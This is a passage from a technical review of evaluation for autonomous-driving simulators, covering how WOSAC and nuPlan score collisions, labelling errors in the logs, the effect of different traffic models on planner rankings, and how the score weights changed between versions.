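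The winner stayed the same, but the order below it changed. Joint-Multipath++ and CAD, the two entries that generated all eight seconds at once, gained less than most of the others. MTR+++ and the 2 Hz version of Wayformer overtook Joint-Multipath++. Montali and colleagues conclude from the corrected scores that the open-loop entries did worse than those that replanned. That conclusion would have been much weaker with the original scores, because Joint-Multipath++ ranked third among the entries in the table.

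For Wayformer at 2 Hz, the collision likelihood rose from 0.357 to 0.870 and the off-road likelihood from 0.547 to 0.866. Each had a weight of 2/11 in the 2023 score, so these two changes account for the whole 0.15 increase in Wayformer's score. The oracle's score fell even though its likelihoods for both features were already at least 0.999, so some other part of the evaluation must have changed as well.

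### Who is at fault in nuPlan

Because replayed cars can drive into the ego vehicle, nuPlan penalises only contacts that its rules blame on the ego vehicle. For each new contact, the evaluator goes through these cases in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the ego vehicle is stationary, it is not at fault.
2. If the other road user or object is stationary, the ego vehicle is at fault.
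3. If the other road user is behind the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
4. If the ego vehicle's front bumper touches the other road user, the ego vehicle is at fault.
5. Any other contact is on the side. The ego vehicle is at fault if it was between lanes or, in NAVSIM's version of the rules, at an intersection.

The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, has its own version of the NAVSIM score. It treats a vehicle as stationary at speeds up to 0.05 m/s, and an object as behind the ego vehicle if its direction is more than 150 degrees from straight ahead.

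In the merge scene, these rules do not count the collision against the ego vehicle when the replayed car behind it fails to slow down, even if the ego vehicle braked hard for no reason. A planner that stops across a traffic lane is also not at fault when a crossing car hits it, but it may be if it was still moving forward at 0.1 m/s.

Under the rules, the ego vehicle can also be at fault for a collision it couldn't have avoided. If a replayed car cuts in just ahead of it, the contact is with the ego vehicle's front bumper, so case 4 applies. The self-play study used NAVSIM's fault rules and found some collisions of this kind in a set of 200 especially difficult scenes. In those scenes, its best models had an at-fault rate of 2.1–2.8%, compared with about 0.7% in ordinary scenes.

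WOSAC has no fault rule. If one simulated car runs into another, the evaluator records a collision for both.

### One contact counts as much as eighty

For collisions, WOSAC's evaluator reduces each rollout to a yes or no for each road user. If $k$ of the 32 rollouts contain a collision and the log doesn't, the likelihood is:

$$\hat p_{\text{no collision}}=\frac{32-k+c}{32+2c}$$

Here $c$ is the pseudocount, which Montali and colleagues give as 0.1. Emerge Lab, a research group at New York University that rewrote the evaluator for its own simulator, PufferDrive, uses 0.001 for yes-or-no features. The smaller value fits the published results better, because a pseudocount of 0.1 would cap the logged oracle's collision likelihood at 0.997, and its corrected score is 1.000.

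With $c$ = 0.001, the likelihoods are:

| Rollouts with a collision | Likelihood if the log has no collision | Likelihood if the log has a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 32 of 32 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |

Collisions now have a weight of 25% in the score. A single colliding rollout lowers a road user's contribution to the score by about 0.008, and a collision in every rollout lowers it by 0.25. The top five models on the leaderboard are within 0.0013 of each other, which corresponds to about half a percentage point in collision rate.

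Cornelisse tested this on exact copies of logged drives that had no collisions or road departures. These copies scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies reduced the score to 0.57, a drop exactly equal to the feature's weight. When Cornelisse instead added a collision at every time step of a single copy, the score barely changed. So a collision lasting a tenth of a second counts the same as one lasting eight seconds.

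Counting the steps wouldn't necessarily be better, because simulated cars can pass through each other and the length of an overlap depends mostly on how quickly they drive out of it. The speed of the impact is more informative. The self-play study measured the change in velocity at impact for its self-taught models, one with some human data and one without. In 10,000 scenes, the model with human data caused 62 at-fault collisions and the model without it caused 213. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above 15 mph, and 2.0% of impacts exceeded that speed with human data, compared with 23.3% without. So the model without human data had between three and four times as many collisions but about 40 times as many severe ones, although the comparison rests on roughly one severe collision by the model with human data.

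### Collisions that never happened

The yes-or-no rule assumes that the log correctly records whether a collision happened. Cornelisse checked this on 5,000 random scenes from WOMD's training set and found a collision in 4.2% of the logged trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. The check covered only road users that the dataset marks for prediction, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest.

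Since each scene lasts about nine seconds, a rate of 4.2% would mean every road user crashes about once every three and a half minutes. Cornelisse concludes that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. Two cars waiting side by side can overlap in the log if the software slightly overestimates one car's width. The off-road events are harder to judge, because a pedestrian on a pavement or a car entering a car park may really be outside the mapped road.

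The replays of the recording car support this explanation. They had no collisions, and the car's own track is usually the cleanest in the scene. The tracks of other road users are noisier because the perception software reconstructs them from sensor data.

These errors affect the score most when the log wrongly contains a collision that the simulated road user avoids. If none of the road user's 32 rollouts has a collision, its likelihood is 0.00003, whereas a car in contact with another at every step of every rollout gets a likelihood of almost 1.

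To measure the combined effect, Cornelisse compared two hypothetical models on 5,000 random training scenes. Both copy the logged drives exactly, but Cornelisse set all of the second model's collision and off-road values to "no". The second model scored 0.72, far less than the first, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. That ranking is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses different scenes.

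Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* gives a closer comparison for this score than the 0.82 from the earlier test, because Cornelisse had removed all scenes with collisions or road departures from that test's dataset. Exact copies scored 0.833 on the benchmark's set of 10,000 validation scenes and 0.832 on 229 scenes without such events. Labelling errors don't seem to lower the score of an exact copy, because the copy repeats them.

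If the evaluator took a plain average over road users, the second model would lose only 0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25 × 0.163, or about 0.05, rather than about 0.11. The larger loss would make sense if the evaluator averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods instead. In a scene with eight road users, one likelihood of 0.00003 would then reduce the collision likelihood for the whole scene from 1 to 0.27.

Models can learn to reproduce some of these errors. If the boxes of two parked cars already overlap in the first second, they will probably overlap for the rest of the log, and a model that leaves both cars where they are will match the log. Cornelisse warns that beyond a certain point, a higher realism score may only reflect a closer fit to the labelling noise.

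### Should simulated drivers make mistakes?

The self-play study compared realism and collisions directly. Its models learned from a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. One version also received a penalty for driving differently from a small model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. The researchers tested each model in traffic made up of copies of itself, and then as the ego vehicle in log replay.

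| Model | Realism | Collisions among copies | Collisions in log replay | At-fault collisions in log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, 52 days of human data | 0.755 | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play, no human data | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

SMART collides most often in both tests, but it has fewer at-fault collisions than the model without human data, so the ranking depends on the fault rules. In log replay, nearly two thirds of SMART's collisions are not its fault under these rules, compared with less than a quarter of the other model's. The model without human data drives fast, finishing in 38 steps on average compared with 64 for the version with human data, and it sometimes goes through narrow gaps.

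SMART's 6.1% may also overstate how badly it drives. It learned from logs in which several percent of the tracks contain a collision, so it may have learned some of the labelling errors. Log replay is a cleaner test because the recording car's drives contain no collisions. Even there, SMART has more than twice the at-fault rate of the model with 30 minutes of human data. Unlike WOSAC's entrants, though, the self-taught models had the advantage of receiving each car's destination.

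Montali and colleagues defend including collisions in a realism score because collisions and close calls happen on real roads, where some drivers are distracted. If a careless planner pulls out in front of a simulated car, a collision may be the realistic outcome. Traffic that always avoids a crash would make that planner look safer than it is. Montali and colleagues therefore describe minimising collisions as trimming the tail of the distribution.

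This is a good argument for simulating human errors, but WOMD is a poor source of them. If nearly all its recorded collisions are labelling errors, a model that matches them learns nothing about distracted drivers. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains few examples of rare, dangerous driving, and suggest adding more recorded collisions and close calls to the evaluation data or creating difficult starting scenes artificially.

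Cornelisse proposes separating safety from realism. For ordinary driving, collisions and road departures would be hard constraints, and the realism score would cover only how human-like the driving is. A developer could then tell whether a new model scores better because its cars accelerate more naturally or because they crash less. Cornelisse is mainly interested in models that drive an automated vehicle, where a crash is never desirable, but argues that simulated traffic also needs to be controllable and easy to interpret.

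Separate scores for realism and collisions seem more useful for testing planners. If simulated cars crash at random because of labelling noise, engineers will waste time investigating failures that the planner didn't cause. They can still test how the planner handles human error by deliberately adding distracted drivers, at a rate taken from real crash statistics. They would still need the realism score, because a low collision rate alone doesn't make traffic realistic.

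### Removing collisions after the fact

A team can also reduce collisions without improving its model, by generating more futures than it needs and discarding those that contain a collision. Two of the 2023 entries, CAD and MTR+++, used versions of this method. CAD redrew any future that contained a collision.

MTR+++ chose among paths before the cars moved. Its forecasting model predicted six paths for each road user, which gives about 60 million combinations for ten road users. According to Montali and colleagues, it avoided checking them all by comparing paths two at a time, marking the pairs that would collide, and searching for a group of paths, one per road user, with as few conflicts as possible.

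Discarding futures that end in a crash changes how the traffic appears to behave. Suppose the truck in the merge scene makes room in 70% of futures, and a careless planner merges ahead of it every time. If the simulator keeps every future, the planner crashes in 30% of rollouts. If the simulator instead discards each crash and tries again, up to ten attempts, the chance that all ten end in a crash is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. The planner then looks safe, and the truck appears to make room every time.

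A traffic model can legitimately avoid collisions by having the truck brake when the ego vehicle moves over. Because the truck responds only to what has already happened, it will sometimes brake too late. Pruning instead uses knowledge of what happens later.

Pruning also didn't guarantee a good score. In the original results, CAD had a collision likelihood of 0.311 with pruning, while the 2 Hz version of Wayformer with diverse rollouts reached 0.403 without it. One possible reason is that CAD moved unscored road users at constant velocity, so they could run into the others.

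For the 2024 challenge, Waymo said it would check by hand whether entries met the closed-loop rule, by reading the entrants' code and papers and talking to them. But an entrant could follow this rule for 100 rollouts and upload only the 32 with the fewest crashes. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a method that discards rollouts with collisions afterwards counts as closed loop. They proposed running the entrants' software themselves, which would settle the question because the organisers would decide which rollouts to keep.

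## How realistic does the surrounding traffic have to be?

The same planner's score can differ considerably between replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, even with the same starting scenes and scoring formula. On nuPlan's ordinary scenes, replacing IDM traffic with learned traffic hardly changes which planners score highest, but on other sets of scenes, changing only the traffic can reverse a ranking.

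### One lane change in three kinds of traffic

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a parked van that blocks its lane. A car in the lane to the left is 8 metres behind the ego vehicle and driving at 12 m/s. In the log, the human driver slowed down, let this car pass and then changed lanes. An aggressive planner changes lanes at once, while a cautious one moves towards the lane marking and waits for the other car to make room.

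| Traffic | Bold planner | Polite planner |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The car drives on as recorded and hits the ego vehicle from behind after about four seconds | The car drives past as recorded |
| IDM | The car brakes very hard once the ego vehicle is in its lane | The car speeds up and drives past |
| Learned | The car may slow down early, or close the gap | The car may make room, or drive past |

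The IDM row follows from the formula, in which the only other vehicle is the one ahead in the same lane. For example, a car might have a desired speed of 15 m/s, a time headway of 1.5 seconds, a standing gap of 1 metre, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s². While its lane is empty, it accelerates at 0.6 m/s². As soon as the ego vehicle counts as the vehicle ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of 9.9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

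This explains why researchers describe IDM traffic in opposite ways. Montali and colleagues call it too accommodating, and Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, warn that aggressive planners can exploit its passivity. *nuPlan-R* calls IDM vehicles non-cooperative because they go first at junctions as if the ego vehicle weren't there. Both descriptions are right, because an IDM car yields to vehicles already in front of it but not to those still trying to get there. IDM traffic therefore favours aggressive planners, while cautious ones get stuck.

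Collision rates on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes fit this explanation. In *nuPlan-R*, IDM vehicles collided with each other least often, at 0.17%, compared with 0.40% for replayed vehicles and 0.44% for learned ones. But they collided with the ego vehicle more often (2.33%) than replayed vehicles (1.53%) or learned ones (1.45%) did.

The extreme case is an IDM planner in IDM traffic, where neither accounts for vehicles in the next lane. Hagedorn and colleagues describe vehicles that suddenly "appear" in the lane and cause collisions or abrupt braking. Vehicles can also literally appear when the ego vehicle gets ahead of its recorded position in the log. A better traffic model doesn't help then, because it can't control a vehicle that isn't in the scene yet.

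### SMART traffic in nuPlan

In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with SMART, the learned model that many of WOSAC's leading entries are based on. They trained a version with 7 million parameters on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. Every half-second, it takes in the current scene, including the ego vehicle's latest movements, and outputs the next half-second of motion for the other vehicles. They then tested 14 planners, including a replay of the human driver, and scored them with the same formula as CLS-R.

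The table shows a selection. Test14-hard consists of 280 scenarios, the 20 of each type on which PDM-Closed scored lowest out of 100.

| Planner | Type | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
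| GameFormer | Imitation and rules | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |

On Val14, all but one planner scored lower with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic, and none scored higher. Most of the drop came from time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, which depend on other drivers. Compliance with speed limits and the drivable area changed little. The drop was smaller in scenarios such as lane changes and turns at intersections, where some planners improved. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better overall than they are, but worse at handling interactions.

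They also conclude that IDM distorts rankings, but the distortion is small on these two test sets. For the 13 planners other than the replayed human, the rank correlation between the IDM and SMART scores is 0.99 on Val14 and 0.98 on Test14-hard. Switching from IDM to SMART moves CaRL from a three-way tie into first place on Val14, and a few planners with adjacent ranks swap places elsewhere. IDM therefore gives nearly the same answer as SMART about which planner is best on Val14.

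The type of planner seems to matter more. On Val14, planners trained only by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, hybrids 3.3 and rule-based planners 2.0. On Test14-hard, imitation planners lost the least, at 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for hybrids and 4.5 for rule-based planners. Hagedorn and colleagues infer that fixed rules keep driving stable in easy scenes but can't express the negotiation that hard ones require. The evidence is thin, because only two planners were rule-based and their results on the hard scenes differed. IDM lost 7 points, while PDM-Closed lost 2, less than the average imitation planner.

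The changes were larger in a third test, which used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to nuPlan scenes by hand. In the ten scenarios with the densest traffic, PlanTF scored best with IDM vehicles (74), and the plain IDM planner scored best with SMART vehicles (53). With the switch from IDM to SMART vehicles, PlanCNN and GC-PGP fell from 61 to 0, failing every scenario. PDM-Closed fell only from 62 to 46, but this may be because it never changes lanes and so didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

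With ten scenarios, a single failure can lower the score by up to 10 points. The scores are erratic even within one kind of traffic. PlanTF, for example, scored 41 with IDM vehicles at medium density and 74 at high density, although denser traffic should be harder.

### Always the most likely move

SMART assigns a probability to each possible next move, and WOSAC's entrants normally sample moves from such probabilities. Hagedorn and colleagues always take the most probable move instead, so that a simulation gives the same result every time. This makes planners easier to compare but removes much of the variety that a learned model offers.

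In the lane-change scene, suppose that 60% of real drivers would brake for the ego vehicle and 40% would close the gap. Even if SMART has learned these proportions exactly, the simulated driver brakes every time. A planner that relies on others to brake would pass the scenario, although it would fail in 40% of real cases. If the proportions were reversed, the simulated driver would never make room, and the same planner would always fail.

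It also weakens the argument that the new traffic is more realistic. Hagedorn and colleagues cite a WOSAC realism score of 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for IDM. The 0.76 comes from published results on Waymo's data, where variety counts, and not from the version that drives in nuPlan. They also compare the two models on nuPlan itself, where SMART's average distance from the log over eight seconds was 0.75 metres and IDM's was 9.6. This large difference measures how well each model reproduces what drivers did around a human, which is not quite the same as how they would respond to a planner.

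### nuPlan-R finds the opposite for learned planners

A month later, *nuPlan-R* put a different learned model, a diffusion model based on Nexus, into the same simulator. It controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. The software ranks vehicles by their distance from the ego vehicle and their differences in speed and heading. The highest-ranked vehicles react, and the rest replay the log. According to the paper, this saves computing time and keeps the simulated traffic from drifting away from real traffic.

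With this traffic, the rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower and most of the learned planners scored higher. The paper concludes that IDM had hidden the learned planners' strengths in interactive scenes. However, Hagedorn and colleagues had found that the same learned planners score lower when learned traffic replaces IDM.

The difference is easiest to see on Test14-hard, which both studies used. The last column adds log-replay scores from *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a new planner.

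| Planner | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 67 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 76 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| Replayed human | 69 | 64 | 86 | – |

(The IDM scores are from Hagedorn and colleagues. Those in *nuPlan-R* differ from them by less than 1.5 points.)

The two PDM planners lead with IDM or SMART traffic, but the two imitation planners lead with nuPlan-R traffic. The studies report nearly the same IDM scores, so the difference in ranking must come from the traffic rather than from the planners or scenes.

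One possible reason, suggested by the last two columns, is that the nuPlan-R traffic behaves much like log replay. For these four planners, the nuPlan-R scores are within 4 points of the log-replay scores on Test14-hard, and within 1 point on Test14-random, the easier set. Urban Driver and GC-PGP fit this pattern less well, but the two papers also report different IDM scores for them. Traffic like log replay would help planners that imitate the human driver, because the recorded movements of other cars suit an ego vehicle that does roughly what the human did. It would hurt PDM-Closed, which more often drives differently.

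The replayed human's score fits the same explanation, because this planner does well only if the other vehicles do roughly what they did in the log. Its score on Test14-random rose from 76 with IDM traffic to 94 with nuPlan-R traffic. That is good evidence that nuPlan-R traffic resembles the recording, but pure log replay traffic would also give this planner a high score.

Rahmani and colleagues ask whether a realistic simulator should match the statistics of real traffic or produce plausible reactions to whatever the ego vehicle does. Most of the evidence in *nuPlan-R* concerns the statistical match. Its vehicles match the recorded distribution of times to collision more closely than IDM's do, and their paths are almost as varied as those in the log. A simulator in which many vehicles replay the log tends to score well on such measures. *WorldOcc* (2026), which presents a simulator with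 trainable traffic, objects that nuPlan-R's vehicles only imitate recorded behaviour. SMART also only imitates recorded behaviour.

### Traffic that reverses a ranking

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners in many kinds of traffic instead of choosing one. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts from WOMD scenes and offers eight kinds of traffic:

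- **Existing models:** log replay, IDM, and a version of SMART with a million parameters.
- **Self-play:** copies of a self-taught driving model, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method called PPO.
- **Driving styles:** aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and a mixture of the three.

A single network produces all three styles. During training, it received its reward weights as an input and learned to drive well under many different weights. Aggressive drivers have a small penalty for collisions and a speed limit of 45 m/s. Cautious drivers have a speed limit of 10 m/s and a penalty whenever the time to collision falls below eight seconds.

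A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane. The next table compares PDM-Closed with the PPO model on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes.

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | PPO | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | PDM-Closed |
| Copies of the PPO model | 67.1 | 64.6 | PDM-Closed |
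| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | PDM-Closed |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 | PDM-Closed |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 | PPO |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 | PPO |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 | PPO |
| Mixture | 51.6 | 55.4 | PPO |

Each planner leads in four kinds of traffic. The scenes and the scoring are the same, so the traffic alone reverses the ranking. When aggressive traffic replaces IDM traffic, the PPO model's score hardly changes, while PDM-Closed loses 8.5 points. PDM-Closed then reaches its goal in 59% of scenes instead of 68%, and leaves the road in 5.1% instead of 1.3%.

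PDM-Closed does even worse among cautious drivers. They yield so much that they block the road, and PDM-Closed has to wait behind them because it can't change lanes. Traffic that yields to the ego vehicle is therefore not always easier to drive in.

The choice of scenes matters too. Distelzweig and colleagues selected another 1,000 scenes for interactions such as crossing paths and close encounters, and the PPO model leads on these in all eight kinds of traffic. With IDM traffic, for example, it scores 45 and PDM-Closed scores 24.

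The realism scores don't settle which half of the table to trust. On the random scenes, SMART traffic has a WOSAC realism score of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for IDM and 0.68–0.70 for the four kinds of traffic in which the PPO model leads. An exact copy of the log scores 0.80. PDM-Closed therefore leads in the most realistic reactive traffic, but the score is an average over ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of whether a traffic model responds correctly in the few seconds that decide a lane change. The simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, which limits how far any of these rankings apply to city driving.

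*Driving is a Game* reports a second reversal, on the 30 interPlan lane changes. It compares two planners that choose among the same kind of candidate paths. SPDM, a version of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, assumes that other drivers keep their current speed, while BIBeR estimates how they will respond to each path. SPDM scores higher with IDM traffic (84.1 to 81.2), but BIBeR scores higher with SMART traffic (70.0 to 63.4).

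The explanation is plausible. IDM vehicles behave much like constant-speed predictions, so a more sophisticated forecast can add little. But the first lead is smaller than one scenario's score, and the second equals about two scenarios' scores. The time-to-collision results are a little stronger. With SMART traffic, BIBeR kept a safe margin in 26 of the 30 scenarios, compared with 20 for SPDM.

### Planners that overfit to their traffic

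A planner that learns in simulation can come to depend on the traffic it trained with. The PPO model shows this on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which each planner caused a collision.

| Planner | Copies of the PPO model | IDM | SMART | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

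The PPO model is the safest of the three planners among copies of itself, but the most dangerous in the other three kinds of traffic in the table. Among the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, however, the IDM planner causes more collisions than the PPO model. Replayed cars can't get out of the way, so any planner would have somewhat more collisions in the last column. But between IDM traffic and log replay, collisions roughly double for the two rule-based planners and increase fivefold for the PPO model. It seems to have learned that other cars will always move aside, because its copies did.

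More training didn't solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the model for 100 billion steps, equivalent to about 300 years of driving. Throughout training, its collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself. With IDM traffic, the rate remained about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap between the two rates.

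Models that learn from human driving can have the same weakness. When SMART was the planner on the interactive scenes, it caused collisions in 4.3% of scenes with SMART traffic, 14.3% with IDM traffic and 35.7% with cautious drivers. The researchers suggest that it misjudges drivers who yield more than the people in its training data. CaRL was trained with nuPlan's IDM vehicles. In the densest interPlan lane changes, it scored 66 among IDM vehicles and 29 among SMART vehicles.

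One remedy is to train with varied traffic. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, varied the rewards of its simulated drivers so that they drove in different styles. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the resulting driver as robust, but its training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. They propose a hybrid planner that needs less training. PDM-Closed drives whenever at least one of its 15 candidate paths scores above zero, and the PPO model takes over when none does. The hybrid has the best score in all eight kinds of traffic on the random scenes, and in seven of eight on the interactive ones.

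Benchmarks should test planners in traffic they didn't train with. If developers can train their planners on a benchmark's only traffic model, the benchmark can't reveal overfitting to that model, however realistic the model is.

### How far rules can go

IDM does not account for cars in other lanes, but other rule-based traffic does better. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tests SUMO, an open-source simulator that transport engineers have developed over many years. SUMO has separate rules for following other cars, changing lanes and crossing intersections, with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters in total.

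SUMO can't use WOMD directly, so Liang wrote software that converts the maps, fills in missing traffic-light states and estimates a route for each car. The software also randomly varies the drivers' reaction times and other habits to produce 32 different futures per scene. It handles some road users separately. For example, it holds parked cars in place because SUMO would make them drive off at once.

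| Model | Realism | Kinematic | Interaction | Map | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 1.54 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 1.88 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 5.83 |

(These scores use the 2024 version of WOSAC's metrics.)

SUMO's realism score is 87% of SMART's, but that ratio makes SUMO look more realistic than it is, because even random motion scored 0.41 with the same version of the metrics on BehaviorBench's scenes. SUMO slightly beats TrafficBots, a learned model, on the interaction score. SUMO loses the most points on speed and acceleration. Its fixed lane widths and simplified road network probably also lower its score on the map features.

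Liang then ran the simulations for 60 seconds instead of eight, which gives errors more time to build up. SUMO had a collision rate of 0.5% and an off-road rate of 0.7%, while TrafficBots had rates of 25% and 15%. SMART had a lower collision rate than SUMO, at 0.4%, but a higher off-road rate, at 2.1%. Long simulations are therefore a problem for some learned models, but not all.

SUMO can't reproduce a driver who creeps forward to signal an intention, a three-point turn, or a pedestrian who crosses away from a marked crossing. But its rules are easier to inspect and adjust than an imitation model. An engineer who wants to know how a planner handles impatient drivers can change one parameter in SUMO, whereas an imitation model can reproduce only the driving behavior it has learned.

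### Which ranking is right?

These experiments show that scores depend on the traffic model, but not which traffic model ranks planners correctly. Hagedorn and colleagues argue that SMART brings nuPlan closer to real driving because it matches the logs better than IDM. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the logs only show how real drivers responded to a car driven by a human, not by a planner. To find out whether the SMART ranking is more accurate, researchers would have to drive several of the planners on real roads and see which simulation ranks them in the same order.

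*Sim2Val* (2025) directly compares simulation with real driving, though for a different purpose. It pairs 138 real drives at intersections and 75 on curves with simulations of the same driving policy. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for both the smallest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane's centre. Combining the real drives with several hundred simulated ones reduced the variance of the method's real-world estimates by up to 83%, about the same reduction as collecting six times as many real drives would give.

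This is encouraging, but it doesn't validate any of the rankings above, because the comparison involves only one driving policy. It also uses an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, not nuPlan or WOSAC. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, since the correlation could be perfect even if every simulated car passed half a metre closer than the real one. And if the simulated ego vehicle stayed close to its real path, the other vehicles had little new to react to.

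Data from a real car isn't enough by itself. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing planner to a new vehicle using recordings of 13.2 km of downtown driving. A standard round of further training raised the planner's open-loop score from 0.70 to 0.81, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82% to 78% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 12%. But the closed-loop tests ran in a simulation with generated video and replayed traffic, so they can't show how drivers on those streets would have responded.

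A smaller test could use the many cases in existing logs where a human driver cut in ahead of another car, without putting a planner on the road. Researchers could replay the car that cuts in, let IDM, SMART or SUMO control the car behind, and compare when and how hard that car brakes with what the real driver did. This would test the reaction that matters most in a lane change, but only for manoeuvres that human drivers make.

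## How much do scores depend on the evaluation software and settings?

A score can change a lot even when the model stays the same. MVTE, the winner of the 2023 WOSAC challenge, has published realism scores of 0.517, 0.645 and 0.730. Waymo's evaluator changed between the last two scores, but minADE stayed almost the same (1.674 and 1.677 metres), so the simulated driving hardly changed, if at all.

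### Four versions of the realism score

| Version | Changes | Weight of collisions and of road departures | MVTE | UniMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2023 | – | 0.18 each | 0.517 | – |
| December 2023 | Corrected collision and off-road checks | 0.18 each | 0.645 | – |
| 2024 | Smoother speed and acceleration, capsules, overpass fix, new histogram bins, new weights | 0.25 each | 0.730 | 0.768 |
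| 2025 | Traffic-light feature, time to collision for vehicles only | 0.25 each | – | 0.783 |

(UniMM is the traffic model from Lin and colleagues.)

Published accounts of the WOSAC feature weights differ because the weights changed after 2023. Montali and colleagues' 2023 paper gives collisions and road departures twice the weight of each of the other seven features. Its totals fit weights of 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.99 across the nine features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* lists 0.25 each for collisions and road departures, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and 0.05 for each of the other six features. The 2024 totals fit these newer weights, except that distance to the road edge has a weight of 0.10 because the traffic-light feature didn't exist yet.

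The new weights explain most of MVTE's gain in 2024. Its 2023 likelihoods for the nine features give a score of 0.645 with the old weights and 0.722 with the new ones, which is about nine tenths of the rise to 0.730. MVTE's likelihoods are about 0.9 for collisions and road departures but between 0.2 and 0.5 for speed and acceleration, so giving the safety features more weight raises the total. The logged oracle's score would also rise, from 0.722 to about 0.805, so the new weights brought MVTE hardly any closer to the maximum. The new weights also reverse the order of two pairs in the 2023 ranking. Joint-Multipath++ was 0.002 ahead of CAD with the old weights and would be 0.020 behind with the new ones. The 10 Hz version of Wayformer with identical rollouts was 0.014 ahead of the constant-velocity baseline with random noise and would also be 0.020 behind.

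Most of the remaining gain comes from the kinematic features, whose average likelihood for MVTE rose from 0.42 to 0.45. Smoothing matters for these features because speed and acceleration are calculated from differences between neighbouring positions, which amplify noise. If one position is wrong by 5 cm, then at ten steps a second the speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s just before and just after it, in opposite directions. The acceleration calculated from those two speeds is then wrong by 10 m/s², which is more than the maximum braking deceleration of most cars.

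UniMM's score rose by another 0.0145 in the 2025 version, while its minADE stayed at 1.295 metres. Waymo had moved half of the weight on distance to the road edge, 0.05, to the traffic-light feature. Models of this kind have likelihoods of about 0.98 for traffic lights and 0.68 for the road edge, so the change adds 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.68) = 0.015, which accounts for the whole rise. The group that contains the new time-to-collision filter barely changed, from 0.8101 to 0.8089. The 0.0145 gain is about eleven times the spread in scores among the top five models on the current leaderboard.

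Comparing scores across versions can therefore rank simulators in the wrong order. Under the 2024 metrics, Liang reports 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO, which is below MVTE's 0.730. MVTE's score of 0.645 comes from a different version, so comparing it with SUMO's 0.653 would wrongly put SUMO ahead. Readers also can't infer the version from a paper's date. In 2026, Wang and colleagues, who adapted a driving model from Boston to Singapore, still computed a "WOSAC realism meta score" from nine features with the 2023 double weighting.

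### How often the model has to run

The 2023 rules required a model to observe the scene at every step, ten times a second. In 2024, Waymo allowed entrants to call their model as rarely as once a second and fill in the other positions by interpolation. Waymo's current rules no longer mention this allowance, but they still require each step to depend on the ones before it.

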